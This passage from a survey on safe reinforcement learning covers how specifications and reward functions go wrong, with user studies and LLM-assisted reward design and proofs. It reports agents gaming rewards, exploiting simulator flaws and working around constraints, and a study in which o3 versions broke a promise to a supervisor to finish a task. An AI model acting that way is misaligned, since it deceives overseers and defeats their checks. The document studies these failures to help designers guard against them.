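The outcome with Feng and colleagues' method depends on whether the model allows for the change. In the version with constant unknowns, the bounds can only tighten during a run, so a bound learned on the dry track stays in force after it becomes false. The version for unknown slopes lets the slope vary with position and loosens its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement. A designer who expects rain would need to allow for changes over time in a similar way, or return to the worst-case bounds when the weather changes.

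The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because the calibration runs do not represent the new conditions. Retraining the policy has the same effect, since a new policy may lead the system into states where the network predicts badly. In either case, the designer has to collect new calibration runs.

The safety constraint in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the error bound after a prediction misses and narrows it after predictions that hold. This controls the share of misses over a long period even if conditions change, but not the chance of a miss at any particular step. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) infer hidden quantities such as friction from recent movements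 and add conformal bounds to the shield's predictions. The method performed well in their tests under dynamics that were not in the training data, but their proof only limits the average rate of cost. That is weak protection for the vehicle in the rain, because the first bad prediction may come on the approach to e.

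## Errors people make in writing and checking specifications

A designer can describe the dynamics correctly and still write a rule that permits harm. Suppose a vehicle must brake fully whenever a stationary obstacle is less than 5 metres ahead. It starts 100 metres away and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, so it is moving at 23.9 metres per second when the rule takes effect. It then brakes at 3 metres per second squared and hits the obstacle at 23.2 metres per second without breaking the rule.

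The table sorts such errors by where they enter.

| Where it enters | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | A variable is missing | The rule above mentions distance but not speed. |
| Time | The step convention is wrong | The shield assumes that the vehicle moves at its new speed, but the simulator uses the old one. |
| Numbers | Units are mixed | Someone enters a limit of 50 km/h as 50 metres per second, so the agent may drive at 180 km/h. |
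| Strictness | An average replaces "never" | The designer wants no collisions but sets a limit of 0.01 collisions per run on average. |
| Circumstances | An assumption is unstated | A braking rule works only if the vehicle starts inside the safe set, and nobody wrote that down. |
| Permitted behaviour | Nothing satisfies the rule | A train must wait at a platform for 30 seconds and clear the same track within 20. |
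| Permitted behaviour | Doing nothing satisfies the rule | A vehicle that never moves obeys a rule that forbids only collisions. |

A program can detect the last two errors from the rule and the dynamics alone. The others usually produce a rule that is consistent and achievable but differs from what the designer meant, so someone has to compare the two. Experiments on temporal logic suggest that people do this badly.

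### Writing rules in temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write LTL, the language of the water tank's valve rule. They began the project after a roboticist's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, all about simple subjects such as a panel with three lights.

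Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later ran similar tests with new groups, reported in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
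| 31 novices before a lecture on LTL, 2022 | 48% | 66% |
| 24 novices from the same course after the lecture | 39% | 63% |
| 40 students of temporal-logic planning, 2023 and 2024 | 16% | 21–25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from a specialist symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

The questions varied between groups, and some of the symposium researchers had only 15 minutes, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas, which a designer has to do, than reading them.

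A common mistake was to leave out the operator G ("always"). Suppose a vehicle may travel at no more than 10 metres per second once it is past a sign. The correct formula is G(past → slow). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment of the run, so a vehicle that starts before the sign satisfies it however fast it drives later. Confusion about G was also the most frequent error among users of an online tutor for LTL. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23% wrong. Confusion about G accounted for 29% of the wrong answers.

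Another mistake concerned the sentence "the red light is on exactly once". In the later study, 14 people, including researchers, wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This formula means that at some point the light is on and then stays off forever. It doesn't restrict what happens earlier, so the light may already have gone on a hundred times. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires the light to be off until that point. If the rule were that a valve may open only once, the wrong formula would allow any finite number of openings.

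Specialists can misjudge such formulas too. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly describe G(red) U ¬red, a frequent wrong answer in the first study, as unsatisfiable. Any run that starts with the light off satisfies it, because "until" requires nothing of its left side if the right side is true immediately.

### Judging a finished rule

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a rule written in signal temporal logic (STL) achieves its purpose. STL adds numerical quantities and time limits to linear temporal logic (LTL). For example, G[0,30](distance > 1) means the distance stays above 1 for the next 30 steps.

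The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic and machine-checked proof. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag and a rule that limited how the blue team could move. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. There were three possible answers:

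- The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plan that obeys it loses.

On average, participants judged 45% of cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would score about 50%, more than the average participant.

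Participants tended to accept rules, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety review, the same habit would lead people to approve rules that permit accidents.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with participants' scores (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Participants who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a rule is correct.

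Siu and colleagues presented the rules as raw formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy, so the symbols can't be the only source of difficulty. I think the main difficulty is considering every plan the rule allows, which is equally hard in English.

These results conflict with the common claim that people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. Siu and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that made this claim. Three cited research on human understanding, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

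Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real robots because the study has several limits. The game was new to everyone, and 13 people is a small sample of experts. Half of the rules were faulty, which may be far from the proportion in real projects, and participants earned money for correct answers but lost none for mistakes. A designer who knows the system well might do better, but most real robots need rules longer than those in the study, which had at most 49 symbols.

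In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. Their 55 participants answered either "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would be right half the time. One group answered directly. Two other groups first had to draw routes on the map. They needed three routes that obeyed the rule and won before they could answer "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost before they could answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program also checked that each route obeyed the rule.

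| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, routes not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, routes checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. In the group without the check, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were meant to obey. But when the rule was invalid, participants who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. An invalid rule can still allow many winning routes, and a reviewer who sees three of them may conclude that no losing route exists.

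### Checks that find errors

Judging a single run is much easier than judging a whole rule. In the later study by Greenman and colleagues, participants also decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a given formula. The planning students got 2–3% of these questions wrong and the researchers 8%, far below their error rates for writing formulas. Novices still got 20–27% wrong. In a good check, therefore, a program produces example runs and a person decides only whether each one is acceptable.

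*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous traffic situations from an international standard into STL and describes STL Debugger, a tool for checking whether a formula says what its writer meant. The user writes a formula, looks at examples generated from it and revises the formula if the examples are not what they intended. The tool helped both beginners and people with a background in logic. The examples should include runs that violate the formula, because users can only tell that a rule is too strict when they see it reject a harmless run.

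Examples are most informative when they separate two possible readings of a rule. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that starts with several candidate formulas. For each pair, a program finds runs that one formula accepts and the other rejects, and a person classifies them. For "exactly once", the program could show a light that goes on, off, on and then off for good. The wrong formula above accepts this run and the correct one rejects it, so one answer from the user tells them apart.

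In a user study, people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed to classify a median of 8 to 13 runs per problem. The procedure reports an error if it eliminates every candidate formula. But if the correct formula is not among the candidates, a wrong one can remain because it matches the user's classification of every run shown.

#### Testing for empty satisfaction

The formula G(past → slow) is true of any run in which the vehicle never passes the sign. Suppose the track is 1,000 metres long and someone enters the sign's position as 4,000 metres instead of 400. Every run then satisfies the formula, even if the vehicle never slows down, so a report of zero violations doesn't show that the vehicle slows after the sign.

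A vacuity check tests whether a rule holds only because its condition never occurs. For a rule that limits a vehicle's speed once it is past a sign, the check replaces the speed limit with "false". The new formula, G(past → false), means that the vehicle never passes the sign. If the model satisfies this formula, the speed limit never applies, and the designer should find out why.

The designer can test whether a policy that does nothing satisfies the rule. If it does, the specification also needs a goal, such as reaching the next station. For a system with finitely many states, the designer can also use the deletion procedure described earlier to check whether any controller can obey the rule with certainty. If the procedure deletes the starting state, no controller can. Greenman and colleagues caution that a formula can pass checks of this kind and still be wrong because its author misunderstood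 the logic.

#### Simulating a simple adversary

One participant in Hurley and colleagues' study imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. If the robot could not get caught, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. This approach replaces a vague question about all possible plans with a search for one bad plan.

A designer can automate the search with a policy that obeys the rule but otherwise tries to cause harm. For the rule about braking within 5 metres of an obstacle, this policy accelerates whenever the rule allows it. A single simulated run ends in a collision and shows the designer that the rule needs to include speed. Even if the simulation produces no collision, the rule may still be unsafe, because a better adversarial policy might cause one.

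#### Proving the rule on the model

A proof covers every run that the model allows, including those that no adversary tried. An attempt to prove that the braking rule prevents collisions would fail and reveal a missing condition. With 5 metres left and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle can stop in time only if its speed is at most 5.5 metres per second. The proof succeeds if the designer adds this speed limit or replaces the fixed 5 metres with the braking distance. The earlier proofs about European trains also revealed conditions that the official specification did not state.

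The proof still depends on a written definition of harm. If the definition mentions the obstacle but not the people standing in front of it, the proof will succeed even though the people are unprotected. A proof should therefore complement a review of examples by someone who knows what the rule is for.

### Refining a rule that is too coarse to learn from

A rule may be correct but give the agent too little guidance to learn a good policy. For example, a target region may include a room the agent cannot leave. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that revises such rules during training.

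AutoSpec works with a language called SpectRL, in which a designer writes tasks such as "reach this region while staying inside that area" and combines them in sequence or as alternatives. The program turns the specification into a graph. Each node is a region, and each link is the task of getting from one region to the next while staying in the permitted area. A separate algorithm trains a policy for each link. If a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries four changes in this order:

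1. Shrink the target to the part that the agent reached, and remove places where runs went wrong from the permitted area.
2. Add an intermediate goal around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to states from which runs tend to succeed.
4. Send the agent through another region that is already in the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested the changes separately in a simulated building with nine rooms, using five training runs for each experiment.

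| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target is a trap | Shrink the target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Shrink the permitted area | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add an intermediate goal | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting states | Restrict the starting region | 40% | 80% |

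AutoSpec raised the success rate in randomly generated 100-room buildings from about 20% to 50–60%. Average computing time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

AutoSpec needs successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a second training algorithm, which spread its exploration over the whole graph, the agent never completed several of the links, so AutoSpec could not refine the specification.

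Every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification provably satisfies the original one, so AutoSpec never permits anything the designer had forbidden. But it doesn't check whether the original rule was right. It can't relax a rule that is too strict, and it has no information about harms the designer forgot to mention.

AutoSpec's changes could make an omission in the specification worse. Suppose the designer forgot to exclude a corridor where people work, and most successful runs pass through it. The midpoints of those runs may lie in the corridor, so AutoSpec could make the corridor an intermediate goal. The agent's measured success rate would then rise even though it would encounter the workers on every run.

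## The parallel with writing reward functions

The corridor example resembles specification gaming, a long-standing problem with reward functions in which an agent scores well on the written objective without doing what its author wanted. Reward functions and safety constraints both replace an intention with a formula, and training then searches for the policy that scores best under that formula. If the formula differs from the intention in any situation the agent can reach, training may produce a policy that leads the agent there.

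### What each kind of mistake does

Suppose a vehicle should stop at a platform 900 metres along a track and must never pass the track's end at 1,000 metres. The reward is highest for stopping at the platform, and the constraint forbids positions beyond the end. The table shows what happens if the designer enters one number incorrectly.

| Mistake | What the agent learns to do | When the designer finds out |
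|---|---|---|
| Reward: platform entered as 910 | Stop 10 metres past the platform | In the first test |
| Constraint too loose: end of track entered as 1,010 | Stop at the platform, as intended | Perhaps never |
| Constraint too strict: end of track entered as 890 | Stop short of the platform, or not move at all | In the first test |

The wrong reward steers the agent towards the wrong place on every run, whereas the loose constraint just leaves a 10-metre gap. The gap matters only if the agent can earn reward there or strays into it while exploring.

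If the designer reuses the loose constraint for a task in which the vehicle earns a point for every metre it covers, the agent will drive to 1,010 metres. Ray and colleagues conjectured that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do, but any unnoticed gap in a constraint transfers too. A constraint that is too strict is easier to notice because the agent does little or nothing, as when the shield never allowed the vehicle with unreliable brakes to move. The designer may then loosen the constraint too far.

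Agents also learn to exploit errors in the description of the dynamics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, retells an experiment from 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, which doesn't work in the real game. So an error in the model can do more damage than its average size suggests. If a model overstates how well a vehicle brakes on one stretch of track, an agent rewarded for short journeys has a reason to brake late there.

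### How experts write rewards

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 examples from earlier work. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent in a boat race earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Dharna and colleagues add that its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, although it never finished the race.

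Krakovna and colleagues warn that a good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a small mistake in the reward function matters more as algorithms improve. A loose constraint also matters more as algorithms improve, for the same reason.

Designers usually correct rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that the authors who described their process, for eight publications in total, had all adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked satisfactory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward this way.

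Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to spend as much time as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53% of them, the best policy under the chosen values did not do the task in every layout.

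One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible. If the food is 9 steps from the water, a successful trip takes 9 steps there at 0.3, about 10 steps of eating at 1, and 9 steps back at −1. This earns roughly 3.7 over 28 steps, while an agent that stays at the water earns 8.4 in the same time.

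Whether a reward function is right can depend on the dynamics, just as a safe set does. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' reward functions encoded the task, but only 47% did when the two were as far apart as possible.

Most participants (83%) had ranked the states by how good each one is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. People who leave the "always" operator out of a temporal-logic formula make a similar mistake. In both cases, the writer describes single moments correctly but overlooks how the specification applies to a whole run.

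Trial and error also fits the reward to one learning algorithm. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 22 participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward function that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's earlier reward function scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, while its replacement scored 1,031. Costs can be just as specific to an algorithm, as the cost for approaching obstacles showed.

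A designer can also check a reward function without training an agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares a reward function's ranking of behaviours with a person's. The comparison resembles the checks in the previous section, where people classified example runs, and it likewise fails if the person's answers don't reflect what they want.

### Letting a language model do the trial and error

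Language models can now write and revise reward functions automatically. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents a benchmark called BIRD and uses it to compare six methods on simulated robot tasks. In five of them, a search runs as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the environment and writes eight reward functions.
2. A program trains one policy with each reward function and ranks the results.
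3. The language model receives feedback on the results and writes eight new reward functions.

After five rounds, the search has trained 40 policies. The sixth method, CARD, writes only one reward function per round.

A method called REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks and came second to another, RDA, in the fourth. None of the others was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as keeping a larger population of candidates or asking an AI judge to rate each policy several times. Only four clearly helped:

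- showing the language model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training

The researchers then added a few simple choices to RDA. The two resulting methods took first and second place overall, although one had no access to the benchmark's scores during its search.

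More rounds did not generally bring the rewards closer to the one supplied with the benchmark. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The search finds rewards that train good policies but may not describe the task accurately.

Higher scores did not always mean better behaviour either. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for how fully and how naturally the robot had done the task, without knowing which method had produced each clip. Their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores closely in simple arm tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.36 for robots assisting a patient and 0.26 for a humanoid robot that had to walk or crawl.

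The humanoid's benchmark reward depends on its posture, its forward speed and how little effort it uses. Of 67 trained policies, nine reached more than 75% on this reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether training was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, yet both scored about as well. The problem is therefore in the reward itself, and a different learning algorithm would not fix it.

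Another policy had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward combines terms for contact force with terms for distance, orientation and speed, so good values on the other terms can make up for a dangerous force, which a separate limit on force would not allow.

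There were only two raters, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But the result for the humanoid is probably not just a matter of taste, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

An AI judge is not yet a good substitute for human raters here. On a scale from 0 to 1, its completion ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the humans. A search that relies on such a judge gets the least accurate feedback when its policies are already good.

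### Charging for known loopholes

If a reward has a known loophole, the designer can keep the reward and add a cost for using the loophole. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this with a simulated cleaning robot. The robot should carry four units of dirt to a bin, one at a time. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that look clean, so it can also earn reward by covering dirt with a rug or by picking dirt up and never delivering it.

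An agent trained on the sensor reward alone covered two units and delivered none. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for each covered unit and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. This agent covered nothing and delivered two units.

The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the number of deliveries fell back towards that of the first agent even with the penalty still in place. An experiment with the demonstrations but no penalty would separate the two effects, but Osei does not report one.

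Osei describes the final policy as free of both tricks, but its reported cost was 1. Since the policy covered nothing, it must have picked up one unit and failed to deliver it. Discounting may have contributed. Training used a discount factor of 0.95, so a penalty of 2 that comes 14 steps later is worth 0.98, less than the reward of 1 for picking up the dirt. In a 40-step run, the penalty therefore doesn't deter an agent from picking up dirt early and keeping it, although the agent would gain more by delivering that unit and fetching another.

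The table shows how the reward and the cost treat each unit of dirt. The last row describes an invented loophole that is not in Osei's gridworld.

| What happens to the dirt | Sensor reward | Deliveries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and keeps it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot pushes it through a doorway, out of the sensor's view | 1 | 0 | 0 |

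In the first three rows, the sensor reward equals deliveries plus cost. Osei proves that this holds for every run in the gridworld, so the cost is exactly how much the sensor reward overstates deliveries. If a hard limit kept the cost at K or less, deliveries would be at least the sensor reward minus K.

The doorway breaks this guarantee. A robot that pushes out all four units earns a sensor reward of 4 and incurs zero cost, so the formula gives four deliveries when there are none. The cost does not protect against a trick that nobody listed. It may even encourage the trick, because after the penalty, covering a unit loses a point overall, while pushing it through the doorway still gains one.

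Osei acknowledges that the proof depends on having only three possible outcomes, and tests no other case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that hard constraints can sometimes remove a loophole more directly than softer methods, but what they guarantee depends on the quantity they control.

### Why separate constraints can still help

A constraint can cover unlisted tricks if it refers to the harmful outcome instead of the ways of causing it. The rule that a vehicle must not pass e does not mention late braking, excessive speed or any other cause. If the description of the dynamics is correct, a safe set calculated from this rule also protects against strategies nobody imagined. Osei's cost could not work this way, because the exercise assumes the robot's training program cannot observe deliveries.

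Force on a patient's arm is a better candidate, because a sensor can measure it and the limit doesn't depend on whether the robot is scratching, feeding or washing the patient. The designer can also keep the same limit while changing the reward, which matters when people or language models design rewards by trial and error. A BIRD search, for example, trains policies on up to 40 different reward functions. A shield with a correct force limit would protect the patient from excessive force under all of these policies, even if most of the rewards were bad.

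There is also a theoretical argument for restricting the agent. According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that designers cannot prevent reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward) without restricting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation. A safety constraint restricts the set of policies, but the result doesn't imply that any particular restriction is enough. A constraint meant to prevent collisions, for example, may still allow plenty of reward hacking.

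### How the problem can reappear

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can obey every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. The boat in the lagoon repeatedly crashed into other boats. If a constraint had forbidden collisions, the boat could have circled more carefully but still would not have finished the race. To get it to finish, the designer has to change the reward.

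A more fundamental objection is that agents find ways around constraints too. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI system that aims to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. Its programmers penalise this, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, and it starts to research a new one. They forbid it to administer any drugs, and it plans to pay people to administer them. Each time, the system switches to the most similar plan that the penalties don't cover.

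The Arbital article concerns penalties, but *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* extends the problem to an agent that maximises a reward subject to constraints, as in a constrained Markov decision process. A reader commenting on the article agrees that such patches fail but doubts that sensible designers would build a system that maximises a formula and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. Osei's experiment used that design on a small scale.

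Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to recur:

- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal.
- There are too many similar strategies for the designer to list them all.
- The designer cannot state exactly what is valuable.

A designer who wants to keep a noughts and crosses program out of the centre square can forbid that square, since no other square is almost the centre. Osei's gridworld is also small enough that a cost on two tricks could cover everything, but a hospital ward is not.

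Real training runs have followed the same pattern. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulator without boundaries, where the hiders won by carrying a wall away from the seekers indefinitely. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the outer walls so the seekers could not use them. Both strategies relied on flaws in the simulated physics.

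Dharna and colleagues note that it is not always clear whether a problem comes from a flawed reward or a missing constraint. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, agents learned to leave the area in which they controlled their army, because the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. The researchers fixed this by changing the simulator's boundary. If they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, the problem would have counted as a flawed reward.

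Arbital recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. Safe sets and shields come close to this, because they permit an action only if the model shows the action is safe. They therefore forbid actions nobody thought about by default, provided the model represents the harm those actions could cause. A shield that tracks only positions and speeds, for example, would let the robot press on the patient's arm with any force.

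Constraints are useful against harms that the designer can name, measure and predict, but they are a poor way to fix a reward that describes the wrong task. They don't necessarily save work either, since finding a good cost function in Safety Gym took as much trial and error as reward design does.

### Rules for language models

A large language model may treat a rule as binding only if it expects to earn reward for obeying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a programming task. Before the test, the researchers trained copies of the model on one of two sets of invented documents about the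 program that grades its work. In the first set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. A version from late in training broke its promise in 87% of runs after the first set and 9% after the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's obedience thus depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader, whereas a program that blocked the tool would have enforced the rule in every run.

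## Specifications written by language models or learned from examples

A designer who writes the dynamics, the rule and the cost function by hand has to know the physics, the logic and the training algorithm. Language models can now do parts of this work, and other programs can infer a rule from demonstrations by an expert who obeys it. Someone still has to check that the result is correct, and the way to do so differs at each stage.

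### From a text to equations of motion

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, tested whether language models can turn a description in words into a formal model. They took 20 hard undergraduate problems about moving objects and reworded them as plain descriptions of the motion. The language model had to write each one in differential game logic, which extends the logic of the train proofs to two players with opposing aims. The procedure has four steps:

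1. The language model reads the description, a list of common syntax mistakes and up to four solved examples, and writes a formal model.
2. A parser checks the syntax. If it finds an error, the language model receives a short message about it and tries again, up to three times.
3. Another program works out when the finished formula is true and compares the result with the textbook solution.
4. The same program checks that the model changes a minimum number of variables. Otherwise, a model that contained only the answer, with no motion in it, would pass step 3.

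Each language model had five attempts at each problem and was counted as solving it if any attempt succeeded. GPT-4o solved 20% of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 45% and o3 solved 70%. Without the solved examples, GPT-4o solved none. On the six problems that none of the three solved, the best attempts may have been correct, but they were too complex for the checking program. In one of these problems, drones chase each other around a shrinking triangle. OpenAI has since replaced all three language models. Newer ones would probably write better models, but that would not help when a correct model is too complex for the checking program.

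One of the problems shows how a small slip can ruin a model. A point covers half of a distance at speed v₀. It then travels at speed v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. The textbook gives its average speed as

2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂)

With a distance of 600 metres and speeds of 10, 20 and 40 metres per second, the first half takes 30 seconds and the second takes 10, so the average speed is 15 metres per second, which matches the formula.

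In the formal version, a player runs the three phases of the motion and decides how long each lasts. Tests check that the speed changes at the right moments. The player wins if a second point, moving steadily at a proposed average speed, covers the same distance in the same time. Only the correct average should allow a win. But in one version, the first phase ended with an assignment that stored the distance covered so far as "half the distance". A player could therefore run every phase for zero time, store a half-distance of zero, pass every test and win with any proposed average, even 1,000 metres per second. Replacing the assignment with a test fixes this, because the half-distance is then set in advance and the player has to cover it.

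The corrected model still did not match the textbook's answer, because that answer depends on unstated assumptions that the distance is not zero and that v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are positive. If v₁ is 20 and v₂ is −20, the point returns to the halfway mark and never arrives, yet the formula gives an average speed of zero.

The automatic check exposed both problems, but only because it had the textbook's answer. A designer with a new machine has no such answer and no automatic way to pick the best of five attempts. Kabra and colleagues point out that the designer can instead compare a physical model's predictions with measurements from test runs. This checks the model well under the conditions of those runs, but a brake model that fits every run on a dry track can still be wrong in the rain.

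### From equations to a proved rule

Once a model of the system's dynamics exists, someone has to prove that a controller keeps the system safe. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave this task to GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-5 analyses the problem, then writes a proof script, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and writes a new one.

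They tried this on five problems that the prover's own automation could not solve. GPT-5 proved all five when it received a summary of earlier attempts, but only two when it received the full record. The table gives the cost of the calls to GPT-5. The proof column covers eight parallel attempts per problem, and the last column covers a harder task, described below, with a budget of $10.

| Problem | Cost of proof | Cost of finding a strategy |
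|---|---|---|
| Coolant in a nuclear plant | $12.70 | $10.00 |
| Train with air brakes | $12.20 | $5.50 |
| Predators and prey | $15.60 | $2.80 |
| Chemical reaction | $5.70 | $0.70 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | $8.80 | $0.70 |

An expert had needed three days to prove the coolant problem by hand. GPT-5's two sets of attempts took 47 and 40 minutes.

In the predator problem, a forest department must keep the numbers of prey (x) and predators (y) above set minimums forever. It can add animals at intervals but cannot remove any, and an opponent decides how long each interval lasts. The populations follow

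x' = ax − bxy
y' = dxy − gy

GPT-5's proof uses the point where both populations' rates of change are zero, x = g/d and y = a/b. With a = 0.5, b = 0.01, d = 0.001 and g = 0.2, this point is 200 prey and 50 predators. Per unit of time, prey gain 100 animals and lose 100 to predators, while predators gain 10 and lose 10. A department that starts with 150 prey and 40 predators adds 50 prey and 10 predators, and the numbers then stay constant however long the interval lasts.

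The proof is correct, but a real forest department could not rely on it. In the model, the department can add any number of animals, including fractions of one, and the strategy needs an exact count. If the count is slightly off, the populations start to cycle. Once there are more than 200 prey, the strategy no longer applies, because the department cannot remove prey.

The harder task is to find the strategy. The user describes it in words, and the program must work out exactly which actions are permitted and the starting conditions under which they work. The program works backwards from the goal, calculating the easy steps itself and using GPT-5 to guess the rest. KeYmaera X or an arithmetic solver checks each guess. If a guess fails, GPT-5 either attempts a longer proof or returns to an earlier guess that may have been wrong. This method succeeded on four of the five problems and apparently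 failed on the coolant system, which used up the whole budget.

In a variant without the initial planning step, the program produced verified strategies for three problems, but one of them was not the strategy the user had described. The prover had confirmed that this strategy could not lose the game. The prover does not check whether a strategy matches the user's request, so the user has to do that.

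The same gap exists in ordinary software. A language model might prove that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof would not cover multi-threaded programs, larger inputs, or wrong results that cause no crash.

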